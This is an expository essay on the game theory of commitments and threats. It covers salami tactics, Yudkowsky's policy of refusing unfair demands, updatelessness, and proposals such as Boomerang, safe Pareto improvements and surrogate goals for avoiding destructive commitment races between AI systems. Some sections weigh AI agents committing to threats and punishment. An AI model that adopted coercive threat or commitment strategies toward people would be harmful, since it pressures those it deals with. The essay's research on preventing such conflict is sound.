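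Vague limits make a commitment easier to get round. Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* that when it is unclear whether someone has crossed a line, both sides will want to decide that they haven't, because both would suffer if the threat were carried out. The opponent can foresee that the committed player will use any room for judgement to avoid acting on the threat. Making the limit clearer helps, but only up to a point. A government that has firmly promised to defend its border still won't start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across it. Some violations are always too small to trigger the commitment, and usually nobody knows exactly how large a violation has to be.

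The opponent can probe the commitment at little risk and learn a lot about how firm it is. For example, a vehicle strays into a forbidden lane, or an aircraft crosses a border. If the other side objects, the intruder calls it an accident, which makes a violent reaction harder to justify and lets the intruder withdraw without appearing to back down. If no one objects, the intruder does it again on a larger scale and can soon claim an established right. Schelling interprets the communist countries' use of "volunteers" in foreign conflicts in this way.

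The running example shows why small steps are hard to resist. Suppose A holds the whole road, which gives A the winner's payoff of 1. B takes it over a tenth at a time, and each tenth lowers A's payoff by 0.2, until A has the loser's payoff of -1. Suppose A also incurs a one-time penalty of 10 at the first concession. If B demanded the whole road at once, giving way would leave A with -11, so A would rather crash and get -10. But if B asks for only a tenth, giving way leaves A with -9.2, which is better than crashing, so the penalty doesn't stop A from conceding it.

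A should resist that first slice only if it expects to lose more than five slices in all. B therefore benefits from persuading A that few or no slices will follow. If B's slices are too small to trigger the penalty, the commitment has no effect on A's choice.

Slantchev imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin in stages during the Cold War. It sends military advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the East German forces. After some border incidents, it sends a division to keep order. Then it cuts off the road to West Berlin, and the East Germans offer to supply the city. At each stage, the Americans would have to ask whether this was the invasion they had promised to fight.

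An opponent can also let pressure build up slowly. According to Schelling, landlords seldom throw tenants out by force, because turning off the water and electricity works as well and is less likely to provoke violence. In June 1945, French forces under Charles de Gaulle occupied part of northern Italy against Allied policy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and it left. This is a good example of a more capable opponent defeating an explicit commitment, since the French had said what they would fight over and Truman used a different kind of pressure. But his success depended on an unusual advantage, because the French army could not function without American supplies.

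### Salami tactics in practice

The name "salami tactics" is attributed to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s of having made his rivals cut off parts of their own party like slices of salami. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) uses a formal model and two historical cases to work out when states find the method attractive. He describes each slice as a fait accompli, a change that one side makes without the other's consent and that the other must then accept or try to reverse.

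In the model, a state first decides whether to seize something. If it does, its rival decides whether to retaliate, by military or other means, without knowing how much more the state intends to take. The rival should accept the loss if retaliation would cost more than the present and future influence it could expect to save. Suppose what the state seized is worth 1 to the rival, and retaliation costs 3 and has a 50% chance of reversing the loss. The rival should then retaliate only if it expects that accepting the loss would lead to further losses worth more than 5.

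Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics more attractive: retaliation would be a heavy burden on the rival, the seizure is hard to reverse, carrying it out places little burden on the state, the rival has little fear of further seizures, and the state expects more opportunities for them. The last two conditions favour a state that can hide its ambitions. In a second scenario, the state expects punishment but goes ahead because the gain outweighs the punishment and the rival is unlikely to reverse the seizure.

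His first case is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In 1810, President James Madison sent an agent to encourage revolt in West Florida. Rebels took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge in September, and Madison annexed the area a month later. In 1812, another of his agents led 70 Georgians and nine Floridians in seizing a border town and Amelia Island. Madison disavowed them when Britain protested, but privately told Georgia's governor not to make them return the land. Mobile surrendered without a fight in 1813. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson took every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. President James Monroe said Jackson had exceeded his orders, while Secretary of State John Quincy Adams used the seizures to press Spain to sell territory it could no longer hold. Spain gave up Florida in an 1819 treaty.

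Spain's main aim in those talks was a firm border between the United States and Spanish Mexico. It got one, and the United States renounced its claim to Texas. Six years later, Adams, by then president, told his envoy to Mexico to ask about moving the border.

The second case is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. Russia had given passports to residents of Georgia's breakaway regions, and in 2008 it justified its invasion partly as a way to protect its citizens. In 2014, soldiers without insignia took over Crimea, and Vladimir Putin called them local self-defence groups until after the annexation. The United States ruled out a military response both times. Maass thinks Putin probably expected economic sanctions over Crimea and accepted them, as in the model's second scenario. The Russian prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, though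 Putin may have expected less.

Maass chose the two cases partly because they fit the model closely, and the tactics worked in both, so they illustrate how salami tactics can succeed but are little evidence of how often they do. Neither is a clean example of getting round a commitment, because Spain was too weak to hold Florida whatever it promised, and the United States had no treaty obligation to fight for Georgia or Ukraine. Maass also cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that, since the First World War, states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by seizing it in a fait accompli as by coercive threat. That ratio doesn't measure how often attempted seizures succeed, and many of the seizures may have faced no prior commitment.

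Schelling offers a counterexample. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba by small steps for a long time, apparently without realising that American tolerance had a limit, and this led to the missile crisis of 1962. He suggests that the Korean War may also have begun as an incident meant to be too small to bring in the United States. In both cases, the side taking small steps seems to have misjudged the threshold. Better prediction would have helped it, which fits the view that salami tactics favour a more capable opponent. But a threshold may be impossible to predict if the defender hasn't settled it.

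### Making small steps risky

One defence against salami tactics is to leave the attacker no small steps to take. Slantchev compares the American troops stationed in Western Europe to a plate-glass window. They could not have defeated the Soviet army, but overcoming them would have taken an attack too large to be mistaken for a border incident. He thinks this worked in Europe but not elsewhere. Maass is more doubtful about troops whose main purpose is to trigger a later war, and prefers forces that can stop or delay a seizure. Such forces leave the decision to escalate with the attacker. But attackers usually use salami tactics against places the defender doesn't value enough to fortify.

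Another defence is to cut the threat into slices as well. To deter someone who wants to kick a dog, Schelling advises threatening a modest punishment for each step towards the dog, even though the steps themselves do no harm. A government that misuses some of its aid may not believe a donor's threat to end all of it. Small cuts for small abuses are easier to believe, and if the government doubts them at first, the donor can make a few to show that it will, without doing much damage. This works only if the defender has small punishments and can detect small offences.

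Schelling's third suggestion is to be occasionally unreasonable. A defender who can't respond to every minor violation may still deter them by sometimes reacting, unpredictably, to one that hardly seems to justify a response. He compares this to placing a few booby traps at random when a reliable tripwire is unavailable.

In the running example, even a very small chance that A reacts can deter B. When B takes the first tenth of the road, B gains 0.2 if A lets this pass and loses 9 if A crashes into B, so the step is worth taking only if the chance of a crash is below about 2.2%. Thinner slices would not help B much. With a hundred slices instead of ten, a chance of about 0.2% would be enough to deter B from taking the first one. Predicting A's character better doesn't help B either if A's reaction is truly random.

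However, A will sometimes react to accidental intrusions. If A reacts to 3% of intrusions and B's drivers stray over the line by mistake ten times a year, there is a 26% chance of at least one crash each year, even if B never tries to take any of the road. A can reduce this danger by reacting with something milder than a crash, but must then react more often to deter the same deliberate intrusion.

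## The view that agents should refuse to reward exploitative commitments

A small random chance of a crash can stop B from edging over the centre line. It can also stop A from throwing out the steering wheel, provided A knows beforehand that B won't always swerve in response. People who hold this third view say B loses because B takes the better of two bad options once A is committed. They recommend a policy under which nobody gains by forcing that choice on B.

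The best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who invented an account of rational choice called timeless decision theory. In an exchange with Kokotajlo, he argued that commitment races happen only between agents who act like idiots when they meet an opponent who seems committed. He was especially suspicious of any reasoning in which the agent with less computing power ends up winning.

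### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky explains the policy with the ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't. Suppose A demands $6 and B thinks that $5 each is fair. Yudkowsky would have B agree with a probability just under 5/6. A then earns just under $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so A gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share.

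B gets $4 five times in six, or about $3.33 on average. Together the players average $8.33, so A's demand wastes an average of $1.67 of the $10. A demand for $9, which B would accept just under 5/9 of the time, would waste $4.44. Small disagreements cost little, since a demand for $5.01 would waste about two cents. *Ultimatum Game*, a reference article on decision theory, contrasts this with refusing every offer below $5. Under that rule, two players whose ideas of fairness differed by one cent could both end up with nothing.

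Some waste seems unavoidable, because Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give the other side no reason to lie about what it wants. Yudkowsky designed his rule to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives right. Mikhail Samin explains the rule in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* and notes that B accepts as often as B can without inviting unfair demands.

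People in experiments behave somewhat like this, but more harshly. The first two columns of figures below come from acceptance rates in *Ultimatum Game*, and the last gives the highest acceptance rate that Yudkowsky's rule allows.

| Offer to the responder | People who accept | Proposer's average take | Limit under Yudkowsky's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% |
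| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 63% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 56% |

A proposer facing these people gains nothing by offering less than half. People are also far more likely to accept $2 when they know the experimenter did not allow a higher offer, which suggests they are responding to the proposer's choice, not just the amount. But refusing $2 is much easier than driving into another car.

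In the running example, suppose A has thrown out the steering wheel and B goes straight anyway with probability x. A's expected payoff is 1 - 11x. If B goes straight one time in 11, A gets 0 on average, the same as if both had swerved. If B goes straight slightly more often, A would have done better to keep the wheel and swerve along with B. B's expected payoff is -1 - 9x, so going straight one time in 11 lowers it from -1, which B would get by always swerving, to about -1.82.

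A worse crash barely lowers B's expected payoff. If each driver would lose 100, B needs to go straight only once in 101 times, and B's expected payoff is about -1.98. How often B must go straight also depends on what A would get without committing. If each driver would lose only 10 and they would otherwise have played the mixed equilibrium, A would expect -0.1 without committing, so B has to go straight one time in ten, as often as if B hadn't noticed that A's wheel was gone.

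Samin works through a game of chicken in which a win is worth 5, a loss -1 and a crash -100. He treats a coin toss for the win, worth an average of 2 to each driver, as fair. When one driver has committed to going straight, the other driver, B, then swerves about 97% of the time. B gets about -3.8 on average, compared with -1 from always yielding and -100 from never yielding.

Whether the policy beats always yielding depends on what share of opponents it deters. Suppose every opponent would commit against a driver who always yields, so yielding gives B -1 each time. If a share g of them commit despite B's policy, and the rest swerve along with B, B's expected payoff is -1.82g. The policy is better than yielding if g is below about 55%.

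### Choosing a policy before seeing the commitment

Once A's steering wheel is gone, B's payoff is 9 lower if it goes straight than if it swerves. B's refusal to swerve therefore has the weakness Ellsberg saw in threats. Yudkowsky responds that B should choose a policy for all such encounters and keep to it. Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it acts on the plan that looked best before it learned which situation it was in.

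In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, someone who can predict a player's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the player for $100. If it lands tails, they give the player $1,000, but only if the player would have paid on heads. A player who has seen the coin land heads has nothing to gain by paying. Before the toss, however, a plan to pay is worth $450 on average, so an updateless player pays.

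For B, seeing A throw out the steering wheel is like seeing the coin land heads. At that point, refusing to swerve is worse for B than swerving, but A is less likely to throw out the wheel if A knows that B is ready to refuse. An updateless B doesn't need a device to bind itself, though other drivers must know how B decides. The theory behind this is incomplete. According to *Ultimatum Game*, nobody had derived a solution to the bargaining problem between two such agents from basic principles, and Yudkowsky's rule is an informal suggestion.

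### When to refuse

A driver should swerve for a boulder that rolls onto the road, because refusing won't make boulders any rarer. But if B always swerves for drivers who have committed to going straight, A has a reason to make that commitment.

*Ultimatum Game* distinguishes the two cases by their origin. A farmer should accept a harvest even if the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain. But a player who meets a robot designed to demand $9 should give it $9 at most 55% of the time, since otherwise people would turn themselves into such robots. One reader of Samin's essay observed that companies do something similar when they send complaints to staff who have no power to negotiate. By this test, a customer should treat the staff as part of the company's strategy. To apply the test, B has to know who made the opponent and why, and a more capable opponent may be able to hide this.

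B must also recognise which threats are worth refusing. If a homeowner stopped paying the mortgage, the lender would repossess the house whether or not it had warned them, because repossession is in its own interest. Ignoring such warnings would not make lenders less likely to repossess.

B also needs to know which offer is final. Suppose A opens by demanding $9, which B accepts 5/9 of the time, and offers an even split if B refuses. A then averages about $7.22 and B about $2.78. B can prevent this by rejecting opening offers and applying the rule only to A's last one, as Samin suggests. But an honest partner may come back with a better offer after another deal falls through. The readers who discussed Samin's essay found no specific rule that would let B accept such offers without also encouraging A's tactic.

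The two sides may also honestly disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, the Nash solution gives the first side 5 and the second side 10, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. Suppose the first side demands 6.7 and the second thinks the first deserves only 5. By Yudkowsky's rule, the second side accepts three times in four, and each side averages 5. This is much better than the all-out war in Kokotajlo's story, but together the two sides average only 10, when they could have had 15. They face this loss every time they meet, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. If the second side revised its idea of fairness after each failed deal, the loss might shrink, but a stubborn opponent could then lower the second side's standard by holding out.

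### The policy is itself a commitment

Refusal deters A only if A takes B's policy into account, and DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that A may have good reason not to. B's policy is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. He thinks this solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if other agents choose their policies as the best reply to B's. But A can refuse to let B's policy determine what A does, just as B refuses to let A's commitment determine what B does.

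A counter-commitment has the same problem. If B commits to ignoring threats, A can commit to carrying them out whether or not B ignores them. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, raised this objection to Samin's essay, saying that the threatener and the target face much the same decision. Some differences might favour the target. For example, several targets may be able to cooperate, and DiGiovanni notes that a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. He therefore expects aggressive demands to be uncommon, but doesn't think anyone can rule them out.

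Even an opponent who responds sensibly may commit if enough other drivers yield. When B goes straight once in 11 times, A breaks even against B but gains 1 against any driver who always swerves. If A can't tell the two apart, any chance of meeting a yielding driver makes committing worthwhile. To deter A when half of all drivers yield, the other half must go straight twice in 11 times, which lowers their expected payoff against a committed driver to about -2.64. If 90% yield, the remaining 10% must go straight ten times in 11, and their payoff falls to about -9.18. The policy therefore keeps losses small only if most drivers follow it or A can recognise those who do. An opponent with better foresight is less of a danger to B in this respect, because it knows not to commit against B.

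Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about how rational agents would behave. His original argument concerned consequentialists, and Yudkowsky's B is not one. But he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would be like B. Under standard theories of rationality, an agent should make the best reply to its opponent, and an AI system might follow these theories because its designers chose them or because it picked up the habit early. It might then enter a commitment race before it could change how it makes decisions. People may be poor teachers of how to respond to threats, since they often give in to them.

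Kokotajlo also distinguished exploitation from harm. Nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, because threatening it gains nothing. But opponents who committed to threats without knowing this may still harm it. He was optimistic that advanced AI systems would bargain better than people, though he still ranked the problem among his top priorities.

### Why updatelessness may start a race of its own

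Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent must trade the benefits of learning against the strategic benefits of ignoring what it learns. If agent B's choice depends on what B learns about agent A, A can influence B by committing. B can prevent this by ignoring that information, but then B has to rely on its earlier beliefs, which may be badly wrong.

In the running example, a driver deciding in advance will go straight if they think the other is less than 10% likely to do so. If both drivers start with that belief and stick to their plans, they crash. B can't escape A's influence by learning everything and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would also depend on the facts.

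Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent still learns. It reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so information shouldn't harm it unless someone else will accept a loss to punish it for knowing. Soto accepted that updatelessness is right for an agent that wants to do as well as possible by its initial beliefs. He doubted that those beliefs would be good enough in complex situations, or that different agents would begin with beliefs that let them coordinate. He also didn't think more intelligence would necessarily help, since agents that understand more game theory also face opponents who understand more. He thought superintelligent agents were unlikely to coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

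*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes an improvement in which an agent revises its initial beliefs and reconsiders its plan when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. DiGiovanni agrees that this would save an agent from a commitment it made only because it had overlooked, say, another fair way to divide the gains. It would not help two agents that understand the whole situation but each avoid letting the other's demand affect their own, because they would still be playing chicken without seeing each other's choice.

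DiGiovanni also doubts that general competence will lead agents to the same policy. If everyone wants the same outcome, greater ability can help them reach it. In bargaining, however, agents want different outcomes, and the best way to deal with another agent depends on what it is like. Two very capable agents may have learned different methods from dealing with different opponents. An agent may also have to make a high-stakes bargain long before it is as capable as it will eventually become. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he doesn't think these arguments justify much confidence that they will.

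### The argument that superintelligent agents would solve it easily

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) makes a more confident case, with ASI standing for artificial superintelligence. It argues that agents don't have to commit in a hurry. In its setting, agents learn about each other by simulation, so an agent can think for a very long time about everything else, make its commitment, and only then simulate its opponent. Each agent would choose a demand that the other would likely find compatible, and add a limited punishment in case the other didn't.

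Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both sides end up with 47%, since each is then 4 points short and destroys 2 points of the other's 49%. Demands that overlap by 2% of the pie therefore waste 6% of it.

By 13 April the author had lowered the estimated chance that this would work to 75%. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent can gain by making an exception for opponents who committed before realising that it would do so. Refusing to yield to them deters nobody, because the policy did not influence their decision to commit. But if agents make this exception, opponents can gain by committing blindly. One reader replied that refusing can still punish the earlier decision to commit blindly. The author thought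 this might be right but was less sure than before that commitment races end fairly. The author now defended the scheme mainly as a way to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

Yudkowsky's policy has the same difficulty. When B crashes into a driver who would have committed regardless of B's policy, B suffers the full damage without deterring anyone.

### Making commitments revocable for a while

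Agents that can't reliably avoid incompatible commitments may still be able to make them less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the other's was incompatible. But an agent may fear that its opponent will exploit this promise by demanding more, and therefore stick to an unconditional demand.

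A protocol called Boomerang would give every commitment a compulsory trial period, during which the player who made it can withdraw it. Before the period ends, the player submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it only afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so a player can't gain by leaking the decision. A player whose trial period ends later can make their decision depend on the earlier player's.

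In the protocol's chicken example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, a driver who swerves loses 20, and both lose 100 in a crash. Alice and Bob are three minutes from a collision. Alice throws out her steering wheel after one second, and Bob, who hasn't noticed, throws his out a second later. Each wheel comes back after a one-minute trial period, and its owner can catch it or let it go. Bob submits a sealed decision to catch his unless Alice catches hers. Alice submits a decision to let hers go. Bob therefore gets his wheel back and swerves, losing 20 instead of 100.

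An additional rule lets Alice's decision depend on a later commitment by Bob, if he allows it. Bob can then offer to stop, publicly declare Alice the tougher driver, and pay her 1 if she stops too. If she accepts, Alice gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob loses 1 instead of 20.

Boomerang still rewards the agent who commits first, even by a second, but it gives the slower agent a chance to avoid the crash. The faster agent might also prefer to make an irrevocable commitment outside the system. The protocol's designer sees this as the hardest problem, because solving it means persuading nearly everyone to use the system and making outside commitments harder or less believable. Bob may also let his wheel go to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

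### Making a clash less costly

Another approach is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on what would otherwise have happened. This matters in the game of chicken, where two drivers who each expect to win would both turn down a coin toss.

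*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of chicken in which one driver can also concede, which gives that driver 0 and the other 8. The driver would never concede on their own, because swerving is always better for them, but the combined payoff of 8 is higher than in any other outcome.

Before driving, each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have already committed to actions and payments that depend on what both write. If one writes "dare" and the other "swerve", the driver with the extra option concedes, and whoever wrote "dare" gets 5 of the 8 while the other gets 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve, and each gets -2 on average.

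| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | -9, -9 | -2, -2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers' incentives are the same as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the drivers will therefore make the same choices. A driver who expected to win still expects to win, and no outcome is worse for anyone.

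This method doesn't work in the running example if the drivers can only pay each other. Their payoffs add up to 0 whenever they avoid a crash, and no outcome has a higher total, so in those cases one driver can't gain unless the other loses. The payoffs for winning and losing must therefore stay the same, and the payoff for crashing must too, because one formula has to cover every outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an improvement is possible in almost any game whose total payoff varies if an outsider buys a contract tied to the result.

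*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a way for players to renegotiate only the outcomes that waste value. The players submit computer programs that can read one another. Each program works out the outcome of the original strategies. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they play as before. In one example, two AI assistants each insist on a different meeting time and fail to arrange a meeting. By renegotiating, they can settle on a third time that is nobody's favourite but is better than not meeting.

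Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player is willing to renegotiate at least to the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the running example, that payoff is the -1 for losing. Two committed drivers could therefore replace a certain crash with a 10% chance of a crash and a 90% chance that both swerve. Each would get -1 on average instead of -10, and neither would do better by holding out than by giving in.

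However, the fallback helps only if it doesn't make the drivers more aggressive. With the fallback in place, committing against a committed driver gives -1, the same as yielding, while committing against an uncommitted one still gives 1. If both drivers therefore always commit, each gets -1, compared with about -0.2 in the commitment race without a fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk says agents will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage others to demand more. An agent might have to prove that it would have made the same demand without the fallback, and DiGiovanni thinks this could be harder to verify than other commitments.

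A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats. The agent adopts an extra goal whose loss would do little real harm, and responds to threats against it as it would to equally serious threats against what it originally valued. A threatener can then get the same concessions by threatening the extra goal, but carrying out the threat does less damage. Unlike Yudkowsky's policy, this doesn't require the agent to give in less often. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), for example, the default instructions for one task tell a language model always to give in to highly effective threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that timing matters here too, because a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment.

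## Whether a commitment can be kept from being seen or believed

All three views assume that B finds out about A's commitment. If B can't find out, and A knows this in advance, A has little reason to throw out the steering wheel. A player who controls communication might therefore prevent the commitment. The danger is that A commits anyway, and B drives on without knowing that A can no longer turn.

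### Staying out of reach

Schelling observes that when an outcome depends on coordination, a person can win by cutting off communication at the right moment. One member of a couple arguing by telephone about where to meet for dinner can settle it by naming a restaurant and hanging up. Someone who likes things as they are can turn off a hearing aid when others propose a change. A parent's threat to give a crying child something to cry about fails if the child is crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling suspects that children sometimes know this.

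Conversely, becoming reachable can create a new threat. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo means to execute a prisoner but has no reason to torture him. When the prisoner's sister pleads for his life, Angelo threatens torture unless she sleeps with him. She would have been safer if he had never learned who she was.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in riots. Local police go on living among the rioters, so they can recognize an unspoken threat of later ostracism or violence. Troops from elsewhere are less exposed to such threats and less likely to understand them. Schelling mentions the state troops who put down the 1943 Detroit race riot when local police could not. He also mentions the federal troops sent to Little Rock, who may have been harder to intimidate because they knew less about local attitudes.

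It also matters whether the rioters know that their threats aren't getting through, because a rioter who wrongly thinks a soldier has understood a threat may have to carry it out, which hurts both of them. Schelling therefore wants the soldiers to keep moving, catch nobody's eye, ignore jeers and behave as if they couldn't tell one rioter from another.

This defence depends on a visible lack of understanding rather than on superior intelligence. Brams's omniscient driver could not use it, because he would know A's choice even with both eyes shut. Control over communication helps B avoid learning of a commitment, but skill at prediction makes this harder.

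Sometimes both sides are better off if a message is not officially received. If a motorist plainly sees a police officer's signal and ignores it, he is defying the officer, who then has to write a ticket. If he never looked, he may only seem stupid, and the officer can keep directing traffic. Children avoid a parent's warning glance for the same reason, and adults avoid asking for permission they don't expect to get.

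### Making compliance impossible to prove

The secret ballot blocks a different message, the voter's proof of how they voted. A voter can still hear a threat, but the person who made it can't base any punishment on the actual vote. Both of them know this, so the threat is useless.

Schelling stresses that ballot secrecy must be compulsory. If voters could choose to reveal their votes, a bully could order them to do so and punish anyone who refused. The law protects voters by making them unable to prove how they voted, which also prevents them from selling their votes. Like the soldiers, voters benefit from being unable to act, but here an institution imposes the inability on everyone before any threat arises.

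Hiding the target's behaviour, as a secret ballot does, defeats only threats that depend on finding out what the target did. In a game of chicken, a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel doesn't need to know what the other driver does, so secrecy would not protect the other driver.

A player who wants to be believed has the opposite problem. During the Cold War, each side feared a surprise attack and had reason to prove that it wasn't preparing one. The physicist Leo Szilard pointed out that a country might be better off giving foreign spies immunity than prosecuting them, since they might be the only people who could supply persuasive evidence. Schelling sees President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal as another attempt to solve this problem. A player whose opponent interferes with ordinary communication could likewise look for a channel that the opponent trusts or can't close.

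### A block has to come early, and the other side has to know

In 1957, striking Japanese railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations. Schelling suggests that an engineer could respond by setting the train moving slowly, conspicuously jumping down, walking through the station and climbing back on when the engine catches up. While the engineer is off the train, only the strikers can prevent a disaster. They can defeat this tactic by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they convince the engineer that they have done so while the engineer is still in the cab and able to stop the train.

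In the running example, suppose that the drivers would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium and that B has made sure it can't see A's steering wheel. If A knows this before acting, throwing out the wheel gains A nothing, so A keeps it. B's expected payoff is then -0.1, compared with -1 when facing a visible commitment.

If A doesn't know the view is blocked, A throws out the wheel anyway and B expects -1.9, the same as if B had failed to notice. That is 0.9 worse than -1, so B should block the view only if there is a better than even chance that A will find out in time.

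B needs even better odds if the plan is to go straight whenever no signal arrives. That plan beats giving way only if the chance that A knows about it is above about 82%. The threshold was the same when B raced to throw out a wheel first, because in both cases B relies on a commitment that A has to notice.

A block that comes after A has committed is worse than useless, because B loses the information that would have prevented a crash.

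### When only some signals get through

Attempts to block signals rarely stop all of them. Suppose that B misses a fraction m of A's signals and that A can't tell which ones. When B sees A's wheel fly out, B swerves and A gets 1. When B misses the signal, A's payoff depends on what B does after seeing nothing. If B goes straight, A gets -10, so A's average payoff from committing is 1 - 11m. If B plays the equilibrium mix, going straight one time in ten, A averages -0.1 when the signal is missed and 1 - 1.1m overall.

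| Signals missed | A's payoff if an uninformed B goes straight | Chance of a crash | A's payoff if an uninformed B mixes | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.5% |
| 10% | -0.1 | 10% | 0.89 | 1% |
| 20% | -1.2 | 20% | 0.78 | 2% |
| 50% | -4.5 | 50% | 0.45 | 5% |
| 100% | -10 | 100% | -0.1 | 10% |

If B mixes when it misses A's signal, missed signals only reduce A's benefit from committing. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, A gains 1.1 by committing if B sees every signal and 0.55 if B misses half of them. If B instead goes straight when it misses the signal, A's gain disappears once B misses one signal in ten. Missed signals also lower B's payoff. When A commits and B misses 20% of signals, B's expected payoff is -1.18 if it mixes when uninformed and -2.8 if it goes straight.

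But a B who reasons well won't treat the absence of a signal as proof that A still has a steering wheel. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) analyses this with two competing firms. The leader chooses its output knowing only the probability that the follower will see the choice. If that probability is above 3/4, the leader produces the larger amount, the follower gives way even when it has seen nothing, and the leader gets 7, its full first-mover payoff. If the probability is below 2/3, the leader gets only 6, as it would if the follower could never see its output.

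Chicken has a similar threshold. Suppose A expects an uninformed B to go straight. B would do so even if A kept the wheel, so A's best alternative to committing is to swerve and get -1. Committing gives 1 - 11m, which is better if m is below 2/11, or about 18%. If A expects an uninformed B to swerve, committing is also better than swerving, since it gives 1 instead of 0.

When B misses fewer than 18% of signals, committing is better for A than swerving, whatever A expects B to do after seeing no signal. If B works this out, B will swerve even after seeing no signal, and A gets the full payoff of 1. Above 18%, there is also an equilibrium in which A keeps the wheel and swerves, while B goes straight unless B sees that A's wheel is gone. To escape the commitment, B must therefore miss more than 18% of signals, and A must know this. Below that rate, missing signals doesn't help B, and good reasoning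 only makes B swerve more reliably.

Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier show in *The Limits of Commitment* that a leader who can commit only in certain restricted ways may get less than in any equilibrium of the game without commitment. They apply their analysis to a mediator who passes information about the leader's action to the follower. An opponent who controlled what B learns through such a mediator might be able to leave A worse off than if A could not commit at all.

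### When a signal can be wrong

A missed signal leaves B without information, whereas a false one can mislead B. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even a small chance of the follower receiving a false report of the leader's action eliminates the leader's advantage.

Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The example can be read as a contest between two firms, in which the leader may expand or hold back and the follower may give way or stand firm. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

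| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader holds back, because holding back earns it 1 more than expanding, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore stands firm, and each gets 4. If the leader chooses first and the follower sees the choice, the leader does better by expanding. The follower then gets 2 by giving way and 1 by standing firm, so it gives way, and the leader gets 5 instead of 4.

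Now suppose the follower sees only a report, which is right 99% of the time. If the leader were certain to expand in equilibrium, the follower would already know this, so it would dismiss any contrary report as an error and always give way. But then the leader could hold back and get 6, so this is not an equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader holds back, the follower stands firm regardless of the report, and each gets 4. The same argument holds even if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

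This holds only if either report can follow either action. If the follower had evidence that could exist only if the leader had expanded, the follower would have to believe the leader had done so, which makes physical proof more useful than a very reliable report.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) point out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the conclusion also depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They show that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. If reports are 99% accurate, the leader expands 99% of the time and holds back 1% of the time. A report that the leader has held back is then as likely to be false as true, since 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99. After such a report, the follower is indifferent between giving way and not, and gives way about 49% of the time. After a report that the leader has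 expanded, the follower always gives way.

The leader gets about 4.99 from either action, almost as much as with perfect visibility. It occasionally holds back, which gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the report. This equilibrium exists as long as reports are at least 75% accurate, and at exactly 75% the leader still gets 4.5. In a third equilibrium, the leader expands just 1% of the time and gets only about 4.01.

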